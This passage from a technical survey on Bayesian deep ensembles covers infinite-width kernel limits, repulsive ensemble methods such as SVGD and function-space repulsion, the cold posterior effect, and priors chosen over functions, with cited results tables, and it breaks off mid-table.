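At infinite width, all members have the same kernel and differ only in their starting functions. Finite networks also differ in their hidden neurons. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) isolates this second source of disagreement by using members whose hidden neurons, or features, are random and fixed. Training fits only the output weights, starting from zero, so each member begins as the zero function.

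Each member has $D$ features, more than the $N$ training points. Dern and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. With a small penalty, the difference grows at most in proportion to the penalty. They also trained neural networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Ensembles of three-layer networks, each 256 neurons wide, had nearly the same test error as one larger network with the same total number of weights. In this setting, the ensemble's accuracy comes from its total size and needs no Bayesian explanation.

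Because the average member equals the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the expected squared gap between a finite model and the infinite one. Dern and colleagues conclude that it measures how much predictions would change with more capacity, and that it generally has no Bayesian interpretation. The exception is Gaussian features, for which the variance at $x$ is

$$\frac{y^\top K_{XX}^{-1}y}{D - N - 1}\,\left(K_{xx} - K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}K_{Xx}\right).$$

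The bracket is the NNGP posterior variance. In the one-point example with 200 features, the ensemble variance is $0.75/198$, or about 0.004. If the label were 2 instead of 1, the ensemble variance would be four times as large, although the posterior variance does not depend on the label. So even in the favourable case, the ensemble gives the shape of the posterior variance but not its size. The shape was also wrong in an experiment with 200 ReLU features and six training points, where the two variances differed substantially across the input range.

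This does not contradict the results of He and colleagues, because the variance that Dern and colleagues study disappears as the members widen, while the variance from the members' initial functions remains. Real ensembles have both, and how much the initial functions contribute depends on a network's output at initialisation.

### Networks that learn features

The main objection to all these results is that they apply to a regime that practical networks leave. Training a network with a fixed kernel is the same as fitting a kernel method, so the network learns no features from the data. One NeurIPS reviewer argued that ordinary networks leave the regime quickly and that the change in the kernel is crucial to their success. The reviewer added that training is slow for networks that stay in the regime. The training error along an eigenvector of $\Theta_{XX}$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where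 $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, so a direction with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 times longer to fit. Many eigenvalues are at least that small, so a realistic training run stops before the members reach the distribution that the formulas describe.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks of practical size reach the fixed-kernel regime. A three-layer network 128 neurons wide made very different predictions from its infinite-width limit, and widening it tenfold hardly improved the match. They also tested a limit on how much the derivatives may change near the starting weights, and even a shallow network ten million neurons wide violated it. An image network trained on only 400 CIFAR-10 pictures exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the violation worse.

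This strict condition comes from a proof that a particular optimiser converges quickly, and a network can violate it while its predictions remain close to the kernel formula. In the experiments by He and colleagues, networks of widths 512 and 200 matched the exact NTK posterior, but these were shallow, fully connected networks on easy problems. The objection matters more for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and He and colleagues did not compute the exact posterior there because it would have taken too much computation. That experiment therefore does not show whether the ensemble members sampled from it.

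The objection weakens the repair more than it weakens the negative result. Very wide networks trained from random starts still form deep ensembles, and these do not sample the posterior, so it cannot be true in general that deep ensembles do. The infinite-width calculation does not show whether ensembles of networks that learn features sample the posterior.

Networks can learn features at infinite width under a different scaling. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that if the output is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, the weights have to move substantially to fit the data and the training dynamics are no longer linear. This scaling also removes the source of disagreement that the previous analysis relies on, because the networks all start close to the zero function as they widen. In a linear network with 10,000 neurons, for example, the starting slope has a standard deviation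 of 1 when the divisor is $\sqrt n$ and 0.01 when it is $n$. At large widths, the method of He and colleagues therefore has almost no starting function to complete.

Theorists disagree about how much representation learning the fixed-kernel regime rules out. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes an experiment by Yang and Hu in which word representations from the infinite-width NTK were useless for solving word analogies. The paper argues that many vanishingly small weight changes can still add up to a useful representation, and proposes a way to recover that representation.

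*Beyond NNGP* (2026) studies the probabilities of rare functions under the prior of a Bayesian network (their large deviations), whereas the Gaussian limit describes typical functions. In that analysis, the posterior selects a kernel that depends on the data, even at infinite width.

Independent Gaussian weights describe trained networks poorly, because trained weights are dependent and heavy-tailed. Apollonio and colleagues instead use a prior that gives each hidden neuron a random variance, shared by all its outgoing weights. As the network widens, its outputs converge to a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random kernel. The posterior is also a mixture, in which the outputs depend on one another. This keeps some of the properties lost in the Gaussian limit, but the result describes the exact posterior and doesn't provide a training procedure for sampling it. Adding the function $\delta$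 to each member would not be enough, because in the limit $f_0 + \delta$ is a draw from a single Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

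## Keeping ensemble members apart in weights or in functions

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble train independently, so nothing stops them from learning nearly the same function. Some methods therefore add repulsion, a training term that pushes the members apart. Repulsion lets the networks spread over the posterior, whereas ordinary training would take each of them to a peak. Like a prior, it can make members disagree where there are no data, but it changes neither the prior nor the likelihood, so the posterior stays the same.

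The earlier example with one weight shows the division of labour. The prior is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and the posterior after one observation is $\mathcal{N}(0.8, 0.2)$. Ordinary training takes every member to 0.8. Suppose instead that the members currently have a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $V$, and that each one moves according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{w - 0.8}{0.2} + \frac{w - m}{V}.$$

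The first term pulls a member towards the peak of the posterior. The second pushes it away from the other members, more strongly when they are crowded together. The mean settles at 0.8. The variance follows $dV/dt = 2(1 - 5V)$, so it settles at 0.2, which is exactly the posterior variance.

The prior appears only in the first term, where it and the data determine how far repulsion spreads the members. Widening the prior to $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$ changes the posterior to $\mathcal{N}(0.94, 0.24)$, and the members spread over that distribution instead, under the same repulsion rule. Without data or a prior, the first term disappears and $dV/dt = 2$, so the members drift apart forever.

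### Steepest descent on the KL divergence

The second term above is a special case of a general rule, which D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use to derive their method. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the members' weights and $\pi$ the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \int \rho(w)\left[\log \rho(w) - \log \pi(w)\right] dw,$$

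which is zero only when the two are equal. If a member at $w$ moves with velocity $v(w)$, the density changes as $\partial \rho/\partial t = -\nabla \cdot (\rho v)$. Substituting this and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL} = -\int \rho\; v \cdot \left(\nabla \log \pi - \nabla \log \rho\right) dw.$$

For a given amount of movement, measured by $\int \rho \lvert v \rvert^2 dw$, the divergence falls fastest when

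$$v = \nabla \log \pi - \nabla \log \rho.$$

This path is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the KL divergence, named for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The divergence keeps falling until $\rho = \pi$. Wild and colleagues' noisy training moves the density along the same path, but it spreads the particles with random noise instead of the deterministic term $-\nabla \log \rho$.

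A finite ensemble has no density $\rho$, only $n$ points. D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate the density by placing a smooth bump on each member, with the kernel $k(w, w') = \exp(-\lVert w - w' \rVert^2/h)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bump. With step size $\epsilon$, the update becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left[\nabla \log p(w_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right].$$

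The first term in the bracket trains an ordinary ensemble member with weight decay. Since $\nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)$ points from $w_i$ towards $w_j$, subtracting it drives $w_i$ away from its neighbours. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried the Stein and spectral estimators of $\nabla \log \rho$. With 100 particles, both matched a two-dimensional Gaussian target almost perfectly.

### Stein variational gradient descent

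The idea of repelling particles came from an older method, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed for Bayesian inference in general. They also reduce the KL divergence step by step, but they restrict the movement to smooth functions built from the kernel. The steepest direction within that class gives the update

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_j \left[k(w_j, w_i)\,\nabla \log p(w_j \mid \mathcal{D}) + \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i)\right].$$

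The second term again pushes members apart. In the first term, each member follows an average of all the members' gradients, weighted by how close those members are to it, whereas a member of an ordinary ensemble follows only its own gradient. With one member, or with a bandwidth near zero, SVGD reduces to ordinary MAP training.

Even with two members, both methods depend strongly on the bandwidth. The table gives the members' variance for the posterior $\mathcal{N}(0.8, 0.2)$, whose true variance is 0.2. Two independent draws from the posterior would have an average variance of 0.1 around their own mean.

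| Bandwidth $h$ | Density estimate, two members | Density estimate, infinitely many | SVGD, two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 |

With the density estimate, the members collapse onto the MAP estimate when the bandwidth $h$ is 0.4 or more, because the repulsion is too weak to keep them apart. At smaller bandwidths, the variance of infinitely many members is $0.2 - h/2$, because the bumps account for the remaining $h/2$. The ensemble therefore converges to the posterior only if the bandwidth shrinks as it grows. With infinitely many members, SVGD reaches the exact posterior here at any bandwidth.

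SVGD's two members improve as the kernel widens. Liu and Wang (2018) explain why in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Moment Matching*. They prove that particles at a fixed point of SVGD give exactly the right averages for a set of functions that depends on the kernel. With linear kernels, this set covers the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A very wide bump-shaped kernel behaves much like a linear one over the short distance between the members.

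This advantage may not carry over to neural networks. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies which found that SVGD's particles can collapse onto the MAP estimate as the number of weights grows. D'Angelo and Fortuin also object to averaging gradients across members, because members near different peaks of the posterior may need to move in unrelated directions. Their own update uses each member's gradient without averaging.

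### Repulsion between outputs

As the two-weight model $f(x) = uvx$ showed, repulsion between weights can leave the members' predictions identical. Wang and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the repulsion worked perfectly, because several peaks of the posterior over weights can compute the same function. An ensemble with one member on each of those peaks can approximate that posterior well, yet predict no better than a single network. In their experiments with 50 members, repulsion in weights gave accurate uncertainty estimates for networks with a few hidden neurons per layer. The estimates got worse as the layers widened from 5 neurons to 100, until all the members computed the same function.

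They therefore apply the update to the functions. A function has infinitely many values, so they compare the members only at a batch of inputs, the repulsion points. Write $f_i$ for the outputs of member $i$ at these points and $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's version, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\, J_i^\top \left[\nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_i} k(f_i, f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i, f_j)}\right].$$

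The bracket gives the desired change in the outputs. Multiplying by $J_i^\top$ translates this into a change of weights, as ordinary backpropagation does with the error at a network's output. In the two-weight model with $x = 1$ as the only repulsion point, $J_i = (v, u)$ is perpendicular to the curve of weights with the same slope, so the update has no component along that curve. Members with exactly equal outputs don't repel each other, because the kernel is flat at distance zero, but a slight difference is enough to start separating them.

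Changing only the kernel does not have the same effect as updating in function space. Wang and colleagues also tried SVGD in weight space with a kernel that compares the members' outputs. This kernel treats different weights that compute the same function as identical, so the usual convergence guarantee does not apply. It also averages the gradients of members whose outputs are similar, even when their weights are far apart. On a small synthetic problem, this method greatly overestimated the uncertainty. On three regression datasets, its log scores were about the same as with the ordinary kernel and worse than with the full function-space update. On the yacht dataset, for example, it scored 1.20 and the function-space update scored 1.01, where lower is better.

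### The prior inside the function-space update

The gradient $\nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the sum of a likelihood term and a prior term. The prior here is the implied prior, which has no usable formula for most networks. Two approximations are in use:

- Wang and colleagues draw networks from the weight prior, run them at a few inputs, and fit a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the outputs. In their regression experiments they used 40 draws and four inputs. They need small batches because a covariance estimated from so few draws would otherwise be very noisy.
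- D'Angelo and Fortuin apply the spectral estimator to outputs of networks drawn from the prior, which does not assume that the prior is Gaussian.

The Gaussian approximation can center the ensemble away from the exact posterior mean. In the two-weight model, it replaces the implied prior on the slope with $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, so the members would spread around 0.8 instead of 0.62, however many there were. The error should be small for wide networks, because their implied prior is close to a Gaussian process.

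D'Angelo and Fortuin note that a prior with a known formula, such as a Gaussian process, would fit into the same update and remove the need for an estimate. Such a prior would change the posterior that the members approximate. Moving the repulsion from weights to functions does not change that posterior, because the exact posterior under a given weight prior makes the same predictions in either space. Any difference between the two kinds of repulsion comes from having few members, the choice of repulsion points, and errors in estimating the gradients.

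### Small problems with a reference posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin's clearest result comes from a regression problem with 90 points in two clusters, drawn from $y = x \sin x$ plus noise. They trained 50 small networks with each method and compared the resulting uncertainty bands with those of HMC. Ordinary ensembles and both kinds of weight-space repulsion, SVGD and the density estimate, showed too little uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. The function-space versions of SVGD and the density estimate closely resembled HMC there. Wang and colleagues had found the same contrast on a similar problem with 20 points. Both comparisons are visual, but HMC is a reliable reference for networks of this size.

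The two function-space methods behaved differently on a two-dimensional classification problem with data from five clusters arranged in a ring. The density-estimate version was confident only near the data, whereas function-space SVGD, like the weight-space methods, was also confident far from the data. This supports D'Angelo and Fortuin's objection to averaging gradients, at least on this problem.

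Wang and colleagues also tested how useful the ensemble's uncertainty is for making decisions. In a contextual bandit, a system repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and learns only that action's reward, so it has to explore. Its regret is the reward it loses by not choosing the best actions. On a synthetic bandit that makes exploration especially important, their 20-member function-space ensemble had a regret of 7.5, compared with 42.2 for an ensemble trained on resampled data and 60.8 for a Gaussian process. On a second problem, deciding whether to eat a mushroom, the resampled ensemble did better than the function-space one, with a regret of 2.7 against 4.4.

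### Clothing and photographs

On images, the advantage of function-space repulsion shrinks or disappears. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained 50 networks on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, with handwritten digits as the foreign images, and 20 residual networks on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images. They scored detection by entropy, which measures how spread out the ensemble's average prediction is, whatever the cause, and by disagreement, which measures only how far the members' predictions lie from that average. The table shows the 2021 results for the density-estimate versions.

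| Method | AUROC by entropy | AUROC by disagreement | Accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST** | | | | |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.958 | 0.975 | 91.1% | 0.129 |
| Repulsion in weights | 0.960 | 0.970 | 91.2% | 0.128 |
| Repulsion in functions | 0.971 | 0.980 | 91.3% | 0.125 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% | 0.277 |
| Repulsion in weights | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% | 0.276 |
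| Repulsion in functions | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% | 0.282 |

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion slightly improved every reported measure. On CIFAR-10, it made disagreement among members a better sign of images from outside the dataset, but it made entropy a worse one and lowered accuracy. The ratio of the average prediction's entropy on house numbers to its entropy on ordinary test images fell from 2.24 to 1.97, so entropy separated the two kinds of image less clearly. The best detector of house numbers was still the entropy of the standard ensemble, with a score of 0.843. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on standard ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but on CIFAR-10 all three function-space versions were less accurate.

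Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem with eight residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their function-space ensemble was 93.4% accurate with a log score of 0.218, compared with 93.7% and 0.203 for an ordinary ensemble.

### What these runs can say about priors

According to their appendix, D'Angelo and Fortuin used the weight prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ for the regression problem, the two-dimensional problem and FashionMNIST, and $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1\,I)$ for CIFAR-10. The function-space versions used the priors over functions that these weight priors imply. D'Angelo and Fortuin did not test a Gaussian process prior or any other prior chosen directly over functions.

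Within each dataset, the experiments therefore keep the prior fixed and vary the space in which the members repel each other. So the fall from 0.843 to 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and the rise on FashionMNIST are not evidence for or against function-space priors. Comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of the prior's width either, because the architecture, the number of members, the initialisation and the learning rates also differ.

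One baseline, hyper-deep ensembles, did vary the prior. D'Angelo and Fortuin gave its members weight penalties of different strengths, which amounts to giving them priors of different widths. These ensembles have no repulsion, yet their detection scores were close to those of function-space repulsion on both datasets. They scored 0.968 by entropy and 0.981 by disagreement on FashionMNIST, and 0.789 and 0.743 on CIFAR-10. The same pattern of gains and losses can thus arise without any attempt to follow a gradient flow, so it is weak evidence that repulsion brought the image networks closer to their posterior. No HMC run was available for comparison.

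Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, nevertheless argue that function-space particle methods lag because their users keep to the weight priors of Bayesian neural networks and avoid techniques without a Bayesian interpretation, such as batch normalisation. They train members one after another with ordinary weight decay, and add a term that penalises each new member for computing a function close to an earlier member's. They report that this method performs comparably to ordinary ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution images. Because weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, their objective also combines a weight-space prior with repulsion in function space.

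### Repulsion points

Both function-space methods compare members mainly on or near the training data. D'Angelo and Fortuin use batches of training inputs, and Wang and colleagues add random inputs drawn from a smoothed version of the training distribution. In *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) suggest that this works poorly on images because nearly every training image has one clear label, which leaves good networks little room to give different outputs. They instead propose repelling the members' internal features, so that one network might recognise a lion by its mane and another by its face while both answer "lion". All the members share one final layer, because otherwise reordering neurons would count as a difference. They report higher accuracy and better calibration than ordinary ensembles.

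Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, still push members' outputs apart, but on unlabelled images from another dataset instead of the training images. They argue that repulsion on training images raises disagreement where it should be low and teaches the members nothing about unfamiliar images. If no other dataset is available, they cut the training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shapes that determine the label.

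They also replace the separate networks with ten new final layers, or heads, on top of one trained network whose weights they freeze. This takes much less computation than a deep ensemble, but the heads can only disagree about features that the shared network has already learned. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last three columns show the AUROC for detecting photographs of places, textures and house numbers.

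| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Places | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.8% | 6.8% | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.840 |
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 80.6% | 3.6% | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Repulsion in weights | 80.6% | 3.6% | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| In functions, at training images | 80.6% | 6.4% | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.458 |
| In functions, at TinyImageNet images | 80.5% | 4.1% | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
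| In functions, at shuffled patches | 80.6% | 3.7% | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.861 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 83.3% | 1.7% | 0.777 | 0.839 | 0.823 |

Repelling the heads' weights changed almost nothing. Repelling their outputs at training images reduced detection to about chance. Repelling their outputs at images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, gave better detection than the deep ensemble on all three foreign datasets, although the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated. Only the repulsion points differed between the two output-repulsion runs, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

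In a second experiment, Steger and colleagues tested whether disagreement reflects missing knowledge or ambiguity. They trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and checked whether disagreement was higher on out-of-distribution images than on ambiguous digits. The AUROC for separating the two was 0.939 for a deep ensemble, 0.962 for heads without repulsion and 0.954 for heads with repulsion at training images. It rose to 0.995 when handwritten letters were the repulsion points.

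The remedy depends on choosing suitable images, and the results on CIFAR-10 show how much:

- Shuffled patches made detection worse. Without repulsion, the heads detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.926. With two ways of cutting the patches it fell to 0.911 and 0.779, while a deep ensemble reached 0.970.
- Gains on one kind of foreign image can cost performance on another. In a smaller network, repulsion at images of house numbers raised the detection of house numbers from 0.931 to 0.991 but lowered the detection of places from 0.903 to 0.846.

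The comparison with deep ensembles is also uneven, because only the heads trained on additional unlabelled photographs. Steger and colleagues warn that repulsion will not help if the points do not cover the inputs the model receives in use.

At an unlabelled image there is no likelihood term, so in a full Bayesian update only the prior and the repulsion act directly on the outputs. A good prior matters most here because it determines how much the members should disagree. Without one, how far apart they end up depends on the kernel's bandwidth and the length of training. Choosing the repulsion points cannot replace a prior, because a list of inputs does not assign probabilities to functions. The choice does express a belief that the model should be unsure about images like these, and Steger and colleagues describe it as a way to bring prior functional knowledge into training.

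*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) later compared repulsive heads with deep ensembles and with dropout left on at prediction time. Klein, who also worked on the 2024 method, found that the heads made predictions fastest and gave well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The comparison concerns efficiency on small devices and does not test how closely the methods approximate a posterior.

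### Five members or infinitely many

In weight space, the density-estimate method converges to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity and the bandwidth shrinks to zero, provided the steps are very small and training is very long. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for functions. In the limit of infinitely many members, an idealised version of their method minimises the KL divergence between the members' outputs and the posterior at the repulsion points, averaged over the random choice of those points. If every batch contains the whole training set, the minimum is the exact posterior at those points. The result covers only inputs that the sampling can produce, so the choice of points matters even in theory.

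A push on a member's outputs acts through its weights, so the outputs move by $J_i J_i^\top$ times the intended change, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The matrix $J_i J_i^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel at the repulsion points. Wang and colleagues treat it as constant when they argue that the members also follow a gradient flow in function space. They call this argument heuristic, since the assumption is reasonable mainly for very wide networks. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave the effect of the Jacobian to future work.

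Wang and colleagues tested their approximations on a problem with a Gaussian process prior, where they could compute the posterior exactly. Representing the functions by networks and sampling the inputs in batches added negligible error. But they used 1,000 particles, whereas practical ensembles usually have five to ten members.

An ensemble this small cannot match every feature of the posterior, however well the repulsion works. The covariance matrix of ten members' outputs at 128 inputs has rank at most nine, whereas the posterior's generally has rank 128. Ten members could still have the right variance at every input, but they could not have all the right correlations between inputs, which joint predictions depend on. Wild and colleagues also showed that in weight space, a few particles among thousands of minima are too far apart for repulsion to have much effect.

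Steger and colleagues accept that the limit does not describe practice and give repulsion a more modest purpose. A few members cannot represent every region of the posterior, so they should at least represent regions with different predictions, because otherwise the ensemble will underestimate epistemic uncertainty. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from sampling from the posterior, because members chosen to be as different as possible can overrepresent improbable functions. Averaging the members equally then gives those functions more influence than the posterior would.

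## Choosing a prior directly over functions

Repulsion can push ensemble members apart, but the prior has to determine how far apart they should be. Most of the methods so far derive that prior from independent Gaussian weights. Image classifiers drawn from such a prior often compute functions that look implausible.

### Random classifiers that favour the same classes

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew weights from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ for a 20-layer residual network and averaged each network's class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network put most of its probability on its own few classes for every image. Averaged over 100 draws, the class probabilities were almost equal, so the prior does not favour any class. But under this prior, a typical network gives nearly the same prediction for every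 image.

The scale of the outputs explains why the random networks are confident, but not why they give the same answer to different images. That comes from the correlation between outputs at different inputs. In a very wide, fully connected ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer changes this correlation from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right].$$

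Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The formula does not include the prior variance, so although Wilson and Izmailov's narrower prior makes such a network less confident, the network still ranks the classes in nearly the same order for every image. Biases and residual connections change the numbers. Wenzel and colleagues tried the standard scaling for ReLU networks, which divides the variance by the number of inputs to each neuron, and then also set the biases almost to zero. Each random network still favoured the same classes for all images.

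### Cold posteriors

A poor prior need not matter if the data correct it. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by sampling from the tempered posterior

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \left[\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\right]^{1/T},$$

which equals the ordinary posterior at temperature $T = 1$ and becomes sharper as $T$ falls. Sampling at $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to copying every training example ten times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by ten. In the earlier example with one weight, the mean stays at 0.8 and the variance falls from 0.2 to 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimates.

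A sampling run of 1,500 passes through CIFAR-10 produced 27 networks. At temperature $T = 1$, their averaged prediction was worse than that of a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and log score improved markedly below $T = 0.1$, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the samples predicted better than the single network. For a text classifier trained on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

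The members of an ordinary deep ensemble trained with weight decay are local MAP estimates, so the ensemble resembles a very cold posterior. If cold posteriors predict better than the true posterior, some of the ensemble's advantage may come from how it differs from the true posterior.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for errors in the sampler and found none that could explain the effect. On synthetic data drawn from the prior, where $T = 1$ must be best on average, their sampler agreed with HMC and showed no benefit from cooling. The effect appeared on CIFAR-10 for every prior variance they tried from 0.001 to 10, and it grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider. They concluded that the prior was one cause, though perhaps not the only one.

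In their HMC experiments, Izmailov and colleagues found instead that cold posteriors are unnecessary for near-optimal performance. They attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. A control experiment by Wenzel and colleagues partly supports this. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at $T \approx 0.02$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, and the log scores were almost identical (0.393 and 0.392). However, augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film review classifier did not use it.

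Another reply is that the model assumes too much noise in the labels. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that common priors overestimate this noise on benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are very reliable. They show that in Gaussian process regression, any positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. In the one-weight example, the posterior at $T = 0.1$ is exactly the ordinary posterior for a prior variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.025.

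Classification has no such direct equivalence. Tempering at $T = 0.5$ squares the class probabilities. The squares add up to 0.82 for a network that gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.5 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5, so tempering penalises networks for being unsure. Wenzel and colleagues show that one can restore a proper likelihood by assigning the missing probability to an outcome that can never occur, but they reject this as un-Bayesian. Adlam and colleagues defend low temperatures because these temperatures can better express the belief that relabelling the same images would teach us little.

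### Weight priors modelled on trained networks

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained with SGD and no weight decay, so that no explicit prior shaped them. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and looked more like a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially away from its centre. In convolutional networks, weights at neighbouring positions in a filter were strongly correlated.

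They then tested three alternatives to independent Gaussian weights: Laplace and Student-t distributions, which both have heavy tails, and a correlated Gaussian. The correlated prior gives two weights in the same filter a covariance of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between their positions in pixels. Although this prior is defined on weights, it encodes a belief about functions, namely that smooth patterns matter more. Under it, a $3 \times 3$ filter's response to a uniform patch has variance 25.3, and its response to a checkerboard has variance 4.2. With independent weights, both variances are 9.

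For each combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature, they ran five sampling chains of 2,700 passes through the data and kept 250 samples per chain. The best prior depended on the network:

- In fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, heavy tails improved the error rate and log score in almost every case. They also removed or reversed the cold posterior effect. Results on calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection were mixed.
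- In small convolutional networks on the same images, the two Gaussian priors did better than the heavy-tailed ones in almost all comparisons.
- In a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, correlated Gaussian weights predicted best. They helped most at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect grew. Without data augmentation it almost disappeared.
- On nine regression datasets, the Student-t prior had the lowest median error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The sampler had not converged, with $\hat R$ values between 1.5 and 2.5, so these rankings mean little.

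The fully connected networks give the best evidence that a poor weight prior can cause the cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues do not conclude this for larger image models. They also based the shape of the prior on networks trained on some of the same datasets, although they did not fit its parameters to the trained weights.

Changing the tails of the weight prior may change the functions less than one would expect. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that Gaussian weights already give neurons heavier-tailed outputs as depth increases, as the slope $uv$ illustrated with two layers. In the infinite-width limit, a Laplace prior on the output weights gives the same Gaussian process as a Gaussian prior of equal variance, because the central limit theorem needs only a finite variance. A modeller who wants particular functions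 therefore has to do more than replace one bell-shaped weight prior with another.

### Tuning the weight prior to match a Gaussian process

*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, by Tran, Rossi and colleagues, reverses the usual order. The modeller first chooses a Gaussian process (GP) whose functions look sensible, then adjusts the weight prior until random networks produce similar functions. The adjustment minimises the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one has to move the functions of one distribution to turn it into the other. An equivalent formula needs only samples:

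$$W_1 = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{GP}}\left[\phi(f)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{network}}\left[\phi(f)\right],$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1, and $f$ is the list of function values at a chosen set of inputs. Each round of the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. For tabular data, Tran and colleagues use 100, of which 70% are training inputs and 30% are random points from the input region.
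2. Draw 128 functions from the GP and 128 random networks from the current weight prior, and evaluate them all at these inputs.
3. Train a small auxiliary network $\phi$ to make the difference between its two average outputs as large as possible, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, so that $\phi$ gives a good estimate of the distance.
5. Change the weight prior by one gradient step that reduces the distance.

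The tuning uses no labels. Afterwards, an ordinary sampler draws weights from the posterior under the tuned prior. The simplest version tunes two variances per layer, one for the weights and one for the biases. A hierarchical version draws each variance from an inverse-gamma distribution with tuned parameters, and a third passes Gaussian weights through a sequence of learned transformations.

The network and the form of its weight prior limit how close the match can be. In the two-weight model, no choice of variances for $u$ and $v$ gives the slope $uv$ the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, because the density of $uv$ is infinite at zero. On a one-dimensional regression problem, the learned transformations matched the target GP closely. The network was overconfident where there were no data with the fixed weight priors, but not with any of the three tuned priors.

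The table shows the 2022 accuracies on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, with log scores in brackets (lower is better). The networks are a small convolutional network and two deeper ones.

| Method | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | 20-layer residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.1% (0.855) | 82.0% (0.776) | 87.8% (0.393) |
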